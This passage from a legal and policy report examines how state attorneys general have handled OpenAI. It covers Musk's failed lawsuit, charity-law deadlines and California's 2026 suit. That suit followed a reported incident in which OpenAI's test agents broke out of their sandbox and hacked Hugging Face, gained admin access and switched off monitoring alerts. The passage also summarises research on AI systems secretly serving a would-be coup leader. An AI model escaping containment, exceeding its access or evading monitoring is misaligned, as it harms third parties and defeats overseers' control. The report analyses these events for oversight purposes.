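OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "a substantive one", and Musk called it "a calendar technicality". Savitt is right that the jury weighed evidence, but that evidence was about what Musk knew and when, and the jury made no finding about whether OpenAI had kept its promises. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a University of Western Australia commentary, concluded that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties.

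Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested he would struggle because the timing was a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact supported by solid evidence. In July 2026, IBTimes Australia still described the appeal as one Musk had vowed to file. The article did report a Ninth Circuit appeal by xAI, but in a separate trade secrets dispute with OpenAI.

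### The state has longer

The time limit that defeated Musk does not apply to California's attorney general, who has ten years to bring most charity cases. The verdict does not bind the state either, because the state was not a party to the case. The table assumes that the ten-year period starts on the date of each event.

| Event | Three years end | Ten years end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces its for-profit subsidiary, March 2019 | March 2022 | March 2029 |
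| Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion, January 2023 | January 2026 | January 2033 |
| OpenAI completes the recapitalization, October 2025 | October 2028 | October 2035 |

California's attorney general therefore still has more than two years to sue over the events of 2019. No court seems to have applied the ten-year limit to OpenAI, and the office would have to explain why it had waited. Its promise not to oppose the recapitalization would also make it difficult to sue over it unless OpenAI had misled the office. Delaware's attorney general would have to follow Delaware's own rules on delay.

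In April 2025, California refused to let Musk sue as a relator. If it had agreed, he could have argued that the longer ten-year period applied to him as well. A court that accepted this argument would have had to decide whether OpenAI breached a trust.

The state's practical deadline may be much shorter than ten years. OpenAI was preparing in 2026 to go public, and a judge would be reluctant to undo transactions once thousands of outside investors had bought shares.

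### The request to revisit the deal

During the trial, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, urged Rob Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. Some of the groups had also petitioned him in 2025. In a letter announced on 6 May 2026 in the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition used trial evidence to argue that OpenAI's leaders had judged its structure by what they stood to gain. It also said that OpenAI might not have accounted for all the nonprofit's assets, and that Altman's text messages with Microsoft executives raised doubts about who had chosen the board.

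The coalition asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI's shares went on sale. It also asked him to assess whether the Foundation's governance and its compliance with the California memorandum protected those assets from conflicts of interest.

Bonta's promise not to oppose the deal depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, which gives him some grounds to act. One member of the coalition said that evidence increasingly suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts. But to reopen the deal for that reason, the state would need to identify a particular statement or omission OpenAI made during the 2025 review. Brockman's notes and the text messages would help only if they contradicted something OpenAI told the office then. The 2019 transfers are a stronger subject for a new valuation because they bear directly on what the nonprofit once owned.

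Musk's suit did help the coalition in one respect, by forcing OpenAI to hand over private notes and messages that the public had never seen. An attorney general could have subpoenaed the same documents, but would not have had to publish them.

### The Cerebras allegation

The coalition sent Bonta a second letter on 26 May, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Bosses Face Sacramento Heat Over Cerebras Chip Ties* (2026). The letter concerned OpenAI's multiyear contract to buy computing capacity from Cerebras Systems, an AI chip maker. Cerebras listed Altman, Brockman, OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo and co-founder Ilya Sutskever as investors, and also disclosed their holdings in its filings to go public.

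The coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing". It argued that the holdings triggered both OpenAI's disclosure policy and the approval procedure in section 5233 of the California Corporations Code, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. It asked Bonta to investigate the contract, find out whether OpenAI had withheld details of it from his office, and compel the company to produce documents.

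The allegation is unproven, and an investment in a supplier is not in itself a breach. Under section 5233, a nonprofit can defend a deal in which one of its directors has an interest by showing that the deal was fair, that disinterested directors who knew of the interest approved it in good faith, and that they had looked for better terms. The public record does not show whether OpenAI's board did any of this, or the size of each holding in Cerebras. Musk's lawyers put Altman's stakes at more than $1.65 billion, but that figure covered several companies that had dealt with OpenAI, including the energy company Helion.

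The section also fits the facts poorly. Of the four investors, only Altman and D'Angelo were directors of the Foundation in 2026. The buyer was probably OpenAI Group or one of its subsidiaries, not the nonprofit, and both the Foundation and OpenAI Group are Delaware corporations. The coalition can cite Gonzalez Rogers's footnote to answer the question of which state's law applies, though she was writing about a different section. An attorney general might do better to ask whether the Foundation's directors had used their control of OpenAI Group to manage the conflict. In California, the attorney general's lawyers could raise the contract at one of their quarterly meetings with OpenAI without opening a formal investigation.

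If the allegation were true, the case would resemble that of the executive who diverts assets, but it would be much easier to detect because Cerebras publicly named its investors and OpenAI announced the contract.

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly answered either letter. In response to the 2025 petition, OpenAI (2025) had told Bonta that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations", and its lawyers took the same position at trial. Bonta's office does not seem to have announced a new valuation, a review of the memorandum or an investigation of the Cerebras contract. The office's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI did not rely on charity law.

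## What the states did after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The states responded much more strongly to an attack by OpenAI's own software than to the petitions to Bonta, which concerned money that had already changed hands. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke out of an isolated test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach its servers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI has said it learned what its agents had done only when Hugging Face told it days later. It announced the incident on 21 July. The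 attack was the first serious test of the 2025 conditions, though OpenAI's duty to notify California in advance covers corporate changes, not security failures.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident | 8 |
| Early August | Fifteen attorneys general write to OpenAI | About 3 to 4 weeks |
| 24 August | Alabama serves a subpoena | 42 |
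| September | California announces a formal investigation | 50 to 79 |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena | 79 |
| 2 November | Press reports Delaware's subpoena | 112 |
| 16 November | California sues | 126 |

The 15 attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). They demanded that it preserve all relevant documents and stop the testing behind the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. They also called on it to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct. Such a letter cannot compel a company to stop testing, but a company that destroys records after receiving one risks penalties in later litigation.

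Alabama's attorney general went further and issued a subpoena, which a court can enforce. Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor OpenAI Group is headquartered or chartered in Alabama, so the state presumably relied on the power all attorneys general have over companies that deal with their state's residents.

Bonta served his subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The inquiry covered harm that models might do during testing as well as after release. His office also asked anyone with information to come forward. That request may have mattered more to OpenAI's staff after the company dismissed three safety researchers in October.

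*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) made Delaware's subpoena public a year after Jennings let the restructuring go ahead. It is unclear whether she is relying on the conditions she obtained then, her authority over charities or Delaware's consumer fraud law. An inquiry based on the conditions would examine what the Foundation's directors did with their power over safety, and Delaware is well placed to conduct it because its law governs their duties. One based on consumer fraud would be much like California's. The conditions already entitle Jennings's lawyers to regular meetings with OpenAI, so the subpoena suggests that she wanted documents or testimony those meetings had not produced.

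California sued at most 11 weeks after announcing its investigation, while New York took about 15 months in the NRA case. Bonta's staff had a head start because OpenAI and outside investigators had already published detailed reports on the attack. The state also pleaded its facts "on information and belief", a standard formula that lets a plaintiff allege what it has good reason to think true and prove it later.

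### What California alleges

The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and up to 100 people or organisations that the state has yet to name. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed safeguards that its public products have, and tested the models in an environment they could escape. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

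The complaint also describes incidents that came to light after July, in which agents broke into databases of widely used software code and foreign government databases holding health information. In one incident, OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, according to International Business Times UK.

In another, a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta also cites OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, the Associated Press reported. If agents can do that, a senior executive with the right passwords probably can too, so OpenAI's automated monitoring is a weaker safeguard against a diversion than it might seem.

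The most quoted figure in the case comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is not a count of attacks on outsiders, a distinction Bonta blurred when he called Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI has not published a list of the incidents, so only the company and perhaps the state can tell how many were serious.

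Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled customers when it told the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, and that the company broke its own internal policies. These allegations give the state a claim under consumer law even though Hugging Face was not a consumer and ChatGPT's users lost nothing in the attack.

### The dispute over the subpoenas

Bonta accuses OpenAI of "thwarting" his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI did not answer "detailed questions" from his office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

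OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office, and would continue to do so. He also complained that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the big developers had reported.

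Neither side appears to have published what OpenAI handed over, so outsiders cannot settle the first point. OpenAI did disclose the 80 losses of control, which is more than a collection of blog posts. Only 47 days passed between the September subpoena and the suit, and large companies often spend that long negotiating a subpoena's scope. But if Bonta still had to sue to learn what had happened, the quarterly meetings OpenAI had promised his office had not given him much information.

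Bonta's own record partly supports Pusateri's complaint about unequal treatment. In September Bonta and attorneys general of both parties urged Congress to regulate large AI models, citing serious incidents at several labs. He said that month that he was also examining Anthropic, TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reported. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. A state may still begin with the company that has the worst known incident, and other developers' failures are not a legal defence.

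California apparently sued without first asking a judge to enforce the subpoenas. The lawsuit may serve the same purpose, because both sides in a civil case must answer each other's questions and produce documents, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses.

### What the two claims allow

The first claim is under California's unfair competition law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The state needs to prove only one of the three. An act is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, and a statement is fraudulent if it was likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive. A judge decides such cases without a jury, so the state would avoid the uncertainty that Musk faced in Oakland.

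OpenAI may argue that its posts about safety are opinions on a public question, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made a similar argument about its public statements on working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the Supreme Court of California rejected it, holding that factual claims a company makes about its own operations to win customers count as commercial speech. OpenAI's claims about how it tests its models look much like Nike's, but a forecast or a general aim would be harder to challenge in court.

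California wants an injunction, the return of money or property that OpenAI gained unfairly, and disgorgement, which would make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits will be difficult to calculate because a test earns nothing by itself. The state would need to show how much OpenAI made from models it developed unsafely.

The state is also asking for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how the judge counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control were one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If the judge instead counted one violation for each person who saw a misleading promise about safety, and a million people had seen one, the maximum would be $5 billion. Courts have used the second method, as in 2022, when the California Court of Appeal upheld $302 million in penalties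 against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, calculated at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

The second claim is public nuisance, which the Civil Code defines broadly as harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Courts ask whether the interference is substantial and unreasonable. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger at the defendant's expense. In a case Santa Clara County began in 2000, California courts ordered three companies to pay for removing lead paint from old homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

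Not every court accepts this use of nuisance law. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products. California's case is closer to a traditional nuisance, such as factory fumes, because it concerns what escaped from OpenAI's own premises. But the attack ended after two and a half days, and Bonta has to show a continuing danger to justify abatement. That probably explains why so much of the complaint is about the other incidents.

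OpenAI will also have trouble blaming the agents. Since January 2026, Assembly Bill 316 has barred companies that develop or use AI from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still contest whether the attack was foreseeable.

### Why an office might prefer consumer law

The July attack harmed Hugging Face and potentially other internet users. Charity law protects a charity's assets and purpose, so a suit based on it would have to show that the attack also wronged the OpenAI Foundation. The obvious claim is that the Foundation's directors failed to supervise the company, but such claims are difficult under Delaware law. Directors are liable only if they made no real effort to set up a system for learning about serious risks, or knowingly ignored the system's warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed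 a claim against the directors of an ice-cream maker after contaminated products killed three people, because the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. The Foundation has a safety committee, which makes a similar claim harder.

The consumer claims also avoid arguments about the 2025 deal. If Bonta challenged how the Foundation governs OpenAI Group, OpenAI could reply that he had reviewed that structure for more than a year and agreed not to oppose it. The California memorandum preserves his other rights, but he would have to spend time establishing that it does.

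Consumer law works equally well against a lab that no charity controls. If California wins, it could use the same theory against Anthropic, Google or Meta, but a win under charity law would apply to few companies besides OpenAI. Bonta said at his press conference that the same rule applied to AI as to cars and toys, and that a company needs safeguards before it builds or tests anything dangerous, according to Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*.

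Staffing probably played a part as well. The complaint lists seven lawyers under Nicklas Akers, who runs the office's consumer protection work. They do not include Caitlin Noble, who handled Musk's application in 2025. Many states may have fewer than seven lawyers for all their charities.

California's third option was its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. The Act forbids large AI developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nothing reported about the Hugging Face attack comes near that scale. The state can still argue that OpenAI's statements concerned larger risks, and it could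 rely on a breach of the Act under the unfair competition law without bringing a separate claim.

Other states had already turned to consumer law over ChatGPT. Florida was the first to sue OpenAI, in early June 2026, alleging that the company had concealed serious risks to children. The next week, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about advertising, its handling of health data and the chatbot's tendency to flatter users (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). By November, at least eight states were suing over harm to users, including advice that allegedly encouraged suicide. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. The Florida Attorney General's Office announced that its suit also names Sam Altman, which shows that a consumer suit can name an executive as well as a company.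 California has not publicly named any individual, but it could later substitute a named person for one of its 100 unnamed defendants.

### What a charity claim would have added

Bonta accuses OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If OpenAI Group's directors or the Safety and Security Committee allowed dangerous tests for commercial reasons, they broke the mission-only rule that both states obtained in 2025. A charity claim would make the Foundation's role in the testing and the committee's minutes central issues. The committee might answer that managers never told it about the tests. If that is true, it would reveal a good deal about how the states' conditions work.

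The caption of the complaint cites only the unfair competition law and the Civil Code's section on nuisance. The introduction treats the Foundation and OpenAI Group as one business called "OpenAI". That is convenient for a consumer suit, but it omits the Foundation's power to replace OpenAI Group's board, the feature that makes OpenAI unusual. Under the California memorandum, the state could also have asked the Foundation to use its right of access to OpenAI Group's staff and records. A refusal would have been a breach that the state could take to the same San Francisco court.

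The two kinds of claim also differ in who receives the money.

| | Unfair competition | Public nuisance | Charity law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main orders | Injunction, return of money, disgorgement | Removal of the danger | Injunction, accounting, removal of directors where the law allows |
| Civil penalties | Up to $2,500 per violation | None | Up to $10,000 for violating the charity supervision act with intent to defraud, less for other violations |
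| Who benefits from the money | The state and people who lost money | Whoever faces the danger | Mainly the charity |
| Time limit | Four years | None for ending a continuing nuisance | Ten years for most cases |

California is asking for penalties from the OpenAI Foundation, whose assets Bonta has a duty to protect, whereas in most charity cases an insider pays the charity. If OpenAI Group has to surrender profits, the Foundation's shares in it would also lose value. The sums may be small compared with the value of the Foundation's stake, but a judge could avoid taking charitable money for the company's conduct by holding only the company liable. The state may have named the Foundation because it controls OpenAI Group, and an injunction that bound both would be harder to evade.

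Consumer law is a poor substitute when an executive diverts a lab's assets. His private use of chips and engineers deceives the board, not customers, and it endangers the public only if he takes a dangerous model. The state might sue him and his trading firm for an unlawful business practice, arguing that the diversion breaks the law on theft or charitable trusts, but it would still have to prove the theft or breach. Nuisance law would not help if he had only borrowed engineers.

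Bonta can still ask to add charity claims to the suit, or bring them separately. The events happened in 2026, so time limits won't bar those claims for years. Documents that OpenAI produces in the consumer case could show whether such a claim is worth bringing.

### No interim order so far

No court had ruled on the allegations by 17 November, and California does not appear to have asked for an interim order since. The complaint seeks an injunction, but without a separate motion, a judge would normally rule on that request only at the end of the case. Meanwhile, OpenAI can keep testing, subject to its own pauses and safeguards.

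The omission is notable because Bonta describes the danger as continuing, and the law would help him if he asked. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the Supreme Court of California held that when a public body seeks to stop a violation of a law that provides for injunctions, and is reasonably likely to win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A defendant can overcome the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and OpenAI could argue that halting its training would do so.

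Bonta may have held back because he lacked evidence, if OpenAI has given him as little as he says. To get an order, he would also have to tell the judge what to prohibit. The Hershey judge only had to forbid the trustees from committing to a sale, but an order against unsafe testing would have to say which models it covered, what counted as a secure environment and who would check. A ban on all testing could make matters worse, since developers use tests to find dangerous behaviour before release.

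California also has a financial interest in the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, but the revenue may make any attorney general less inclined to request a halt to the company's work.

Bonta and Jennings issued their subpoenas during terms that end in January 2027. Voters in both states elected attorneys general for the next term on 3 November, 13 days before California sued. OpenAI has 30 days to respond after it formally receives the complaint, and it can first ask the judge to dismiss either claim without hearing evidence. A ruling on that request would probably come in the next term, when California's attorney general could also settle the case, add charity claims or ask for the interim order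 that the state has so far not sought.

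## Could an attorney general stop an executive in time?

California sued OpenAI 118 days after the company announced the Hugging Face attack. An executive diverting charitable assets would not announce it, so an attorney general would have to find out, go to court and win an order while the diversion was still under way. The older cases show how long each step has taken.

### The cases side by side

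| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to court filing | Filing to first order limiting the insiders | Filing to removal or settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey sale, 2002 | None: the press reported the plan before any sale | 18 days | 23 days | Under 7 weeks (trustees dropped the sale) |
| Bishop Estate | Years | 13 months | 22 days, by agreement | Almost 8 months (temporary removal) |
| Trump Foundation | None: the fundraiser was on television | 28 months | 6 months, by agreement | 6 months (foundation agreed to close) |
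| National Rifle Association | Years | 15 months | None before trial | Almost 42 months (LaPierre left) |
| Mission Hospital | Months | About 6 months | None in 35 months | Still pending |
| OpenAI restructuring | None: the press reported the plan | No suit | None sought | No suit; agreement after a 384-day review |
| Hugging Face attack | 8 days | 118 days | None sought so far | Still pending |

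These are prominent cases, not a representative sample, but they suggest that attorneys general lose more time before going to court than waiting for a first order. In Hawaii, the first order came 22 days after the petition, a day faster than in the Hershey case. The Bishop Estate trustees agreed to the order and then broke it, but the case shows that a court can act within weeks if the request is modest.

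The states settled two cases on their own terms before any harm occurred, Hershey and the OpenAI restructuring. In both, the other side needed to complete a public transaction, and the state only had to keep things as they were. The Trump Foundation closed six months after the suit because Trump already wanted to close it. In the slow cases, the insiders kept control of the records and the lawyers while the state tried to prove what they had done, and most of the harm was a loss of money that a court could order them to repay later. The outcome of the Mission Hospital dispute depended on the meaning of a few words.

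An executive diverting charitable assets is more like LaPierre than like Hershey's trustees, because he controls information and is not asking for anyone's approval. Early attention from the state would not be enough to stop him. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, quotes Bonta as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". The suit still came at least ten weeks after the formal investigation became public.

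### Three doublings during one review

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute analysed METR's data on software tasks and found that the length of task models complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.2 months, or about 128 days, since late 2024. At that rate, the length increased eightfold during Delaware's 384-day review.

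AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, could do cybersecurity tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Three doublings would raise that to a little over two hours. One doubling takes about as long as the 126 days between the end of the Hugging Face attack and California's suit.

The figure is rough because AISI fitted it to a small number of models, and AISI warned that such a curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". For its own cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimated a doubling every 8 months in November 2025 and every 4.7 months in February 2026. At the slower rate, about one and a half doublings, or about a threefold increase, would have occurred during Delaware's review.

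The pace of AI development affects some orders more than others. An order listing the safeguards a lab must use can be out of date by the time a judge signs it. An order barring a named person from the lab's computers does not go out of date as models improve. But the damage he can do before the order grows, because three months with an unreleased model are worth more to him each year.

### How a charity claim reaches the executive

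The Foundation owns shares in OpenAI Group, and a shareholder does not own the company's models, chips or other property. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all the company's owners now hold the same type of ordinary stock. If an executive diverted computing power worth $1 billion, the company would lose $1 billion, and the Foundation would lose perhaps $223 million through its shares, if it holds about 22.3 percent. Delaware courts ask who suffered the harm and who would receive the money, and both answers make OpenAI Group the natural plaintiff.

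*Guth v. Loft* (1939) shows how such a claim works. Charles Guth, president of Loft, a chain of sweet shops and soda fountains, used Loft's money, premises and employees to build up the Pepsi-Cola company for himself. Loft sued him in 1935, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order that he hand over his Pepsi shares. Under the same rule, an AI executive could lose his trading firm as well as the value of the chips he used. But Loft brought the case itself, and it took more than three years.

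An attorney general who wants to use charity law therefore needs a link between the executive and the Foundation. The link is easiest to establish if the executive sits on the Foundation's board, as Altman does. A director personally owes the charity a duty of loyalty, and the state can sue him for enriching himself through the business the charity controls.

An executive who is not a Foundation director owes his duties to the company that employs him, and the mission-only rule on safety does not bind him unless he sits on the company's board. The state can then work through the Foundation's directors, who can replace OpenAI Group's board with people willing to dismiss and sue him. They can also use the Foundation's rights as a stockholder to inspect the company's records or to sue on its behalf, usually after asking its board to act or showing that asking would be useless. If the directors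 knew of the diversion and did nothing, the attorney general could sue them and could also accuse the executive of knowingly taking part in their breach. That last claim fails if he deceived them, because misled directors have probably not breached their duty of loyalty. Charity law therefore reaches an executive less easily if he hides his conduct from the directors.

California could also argue that the intellectual property the nonprofit moved into the business in 2019 is still charitable property, and a court might trace it into the subsidiary. By 2026, however, the models an executive would want to steal were ones the business had built since the transfer with investors' money.

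Outside charity law, the state can sue the executive directly, as Florida did with Altman. Its complaint seeks up to $10,000 per violation on grounds that include deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Those claims fit deception of the public better than an executive's deception of his employer. A prosecutor could also charge the executive with theft for the diversion, and that charge requires no link to the Foundation.

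### A charter change or sale that triggers notice

Suppose the executive wants OpenAI Group to merge with a company he partly owns, and the merger would end the Foundation's control. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents. Both boards, their lawyers and bankers, and the other company would already know of the plan.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Foundation files a complete notice; one that arrives after 5 p.m. counts from the next business day |
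| 1 to 5 | The office checks that the notice contains all material facts, and asks for more |
| 5 to 9 | Outside experts, at the Foundation's expense, study the price and the executive's interest |
| 9 | Last day to ask for an injunction, if the judge takes 12 days, as in the Hershey case |
| 20 | Last day to go before a judge for a temporary restraining order |
| 21 | The Foundation may consent |
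| 35 to 42 | Latest date for a hearing on a longer order, if the judge granted a temporary one on day 20 |

The office could sue the Foundation's directors for breach of charitable trust, and would add OpenAI Group and the other company so that an order would bind them all. Its 2025 promise not to object would not prevent the suit, because under the California Attorney General's memorandum that promise does not affect either side's rights over any other transaction. An order would still matter because nothing irreversible happens until the deal closes. The office has a better chance in this scenario than in the other two.

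The executive could try to avoid the notice by proposing to sell one model or one research division to his own firm. The memorandum requires the Foundation's written approval before OpenAI Group sells material assets, but the list of events that require notice to California does not include such sales. If the sale did not amount to a change of control, the Foundation's board could therefore approve it without telling the state. Delaware's right to notice of governance changes would not obviously cover a sale either, and a licence might not need the Foundation's approval.

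If an executive persuaded the Foundation to complete a merger without giving notice, California would have to undo a finished deal. But the memorandum is public, so a buyer would find it hard to claim it didn't know about the state's rights.

### Quiet private use of unreleased models

Suppose instead that the executive does what the opening example describes, and his trading firm uses the lab's engineers, model and chips for 90 days. The engineers know about it, and the staff who allocate chips may suspect it. Nobody has a duty to tell the state, so the outcome depends on whether one of them does.

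California's Labor Code protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to a government agency, and requires the attorney general to run a hotline for such reports. Suppose an engineer calls the hotline on day 30 and the office takes a week to interview her and prepare a sworn statement.

| Day | The office goes straight to court | The office demands records first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | The engineer calls | The engineer calls |
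| 37 | Her sworn statement is ready | The office orders the company to produce records |
| 39 | A judge issues a temporary restraining order | |
| 51 | | Earliest date on which the company must comply |
| 54 to 61 | Hearing on a longer order | |
| 84 | | The office sues, after as long as California waited in autumn 2026 |
| 90 | | The executive has finished |
| 96 | | A judge issues an order, at the Hershey pace |

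Going straight to court stops the executive with 51 of his 90 days left, while demanding records first gives him time to finish. But going to court with one witness and no documents is risky, because the company's own accounts contradict her. A judge might also decide that money can repair the loss from his use of chips and engineers, as a court probably would have decided about LaPierre's travel. The office's request would be stronger if it focused on the model, especially the danger that he will copy it, and asked the judge to act before he learns of the case and deletes the logs.

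A call to the right director might work faster than either course. OpenAI Group's board can suspend an executive's access the same day, and the Foundation's directors can press it to do so. But the director the office calls could be the executive's ally, or the executive himself. The office would do best to call Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, who serve only the Foundation, while it prepares its court papers.

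The order's value would depend on what the executive had taken. It would protect the remaining chips and working hours, but it would not recover a copied model or erase what the model had helped him learn.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power illegitimately. People who attempt this have always needed many others to cooperate, and those others could refuse or talk. AI systems that replace those people, obey one leader or secretly serve him would remove that obstacle. Early, exclusive access to the best models would add to his advantage. The paper concerns future events on a far larger scale than a trading firm, but its argument applies to the weakest point in the engineer's timetable. If the executive gave the work to AI agents instead of a dozen engineers,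 there might be no engineer to call on day 30.

### Replacing the directors first

A patient executive would remove the people who could object before taking anything. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors in 2025 as largely deferring to Altman, so an executive as senior as Altman might not have to replace many of them.

Suppose the executive persuades a majority to remove Kolter and Christiano and appoint two outsiders who will not challenge him. Delaware law lets a board act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing, so a contested removal needs a meeting, and Kolter and Christiano should normally learn of it beforehand. The vote would not trigger California's 21-day notice. If the new directors sat only on the Foundation's board and one of them chaired the safety committee, the new board could claim to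 meet the agreements' terms on independent seats.

On day 0 the office would probably learn of the vote from the news or from the two directors. On day 1 either director could ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to decide whether the removal was valid, under a different part of section 225 from the one that governs the removal of disloyal directors. The attorney general could support a director's request but could not file one. The court treats these cases as urgent, but a ruling may take weeks or a few months. Until then, the court often orders the company to do nothing unusual, which would be the most useful interim order available. A director who wanted to rely on California law and on *Turner* would have to sue before the vote.

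The state itself would argue that the majority used a lawful vote for a disloyal purpose. Delaware's courts accept this kind of argument. In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971), the Delaware Supreme Court stopped a company's managers from moving its annual meeting to an earlier date to frustrate dissident shareholders, although the bylaws allowed the change. But the attorney general would need evidence of purpose. On day 1 the executive might have taken nothing, and the majority could say that the two directors were disruptive.

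Suppose the office waits, the diversion starts on day 60, and an engineer calls on day 90. By then no one on the Foundation's board would help, the company contests every request, and the slow timetable applies. An order would come around day 156, after the 90 days of private use have ended. The state's real chance is in the first week, when it has the least proof, so an unexplained departure of either independent director should prompt an immediate request for the board's minutes.

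### What favours the office, and what counts against it

An attorney general does not need any shareholder's support, which matters most if the diversion benefits investors. If an executive's private project raised the value of OpenAI Group, its shareholders would have little reason to complain, but the attorney general could still object that the project departed from the charity's purpose.

The office has also had unusual influence over OpenAI's financing. Part of the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. SoftBank could reduce its investment in the $40 billion round of March 2025 if OpenAI had not changed its structure by the end of that year, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI therefore needed the states' consent by a date that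 both sides knew, and obtained it 64 days before the deadline. Competitors also gave the office information and arguments. In December 2024 Meta urged Bonta to stop the conversion, warning of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley", KPBS reported.

A stock-market listing could give the states new influence. OpenAI confidentially filed its listing papers in June 2026, according to Lyn. A company selling shares to the public must disclose serious litigation and sizeable dealings with its own directors and senior executives, and lying about either is a federal offence. These rules would have exposed an open contract with the executive's trading firm, but not one recorded only as internal research. Federal law bars states from blocking the listing of shares on a national exchange but leaves them free to pursue fraud.

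The threat of punishment is a weaker deterrent than it looks because the attorney general's office has trouble detecting misconduct. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of the research by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. The penalties themselves should frighten a wealthy executive, who could lose his job, his fortune and perhaps his liberty, and *Guth* suggests that he could lose his profits as well.

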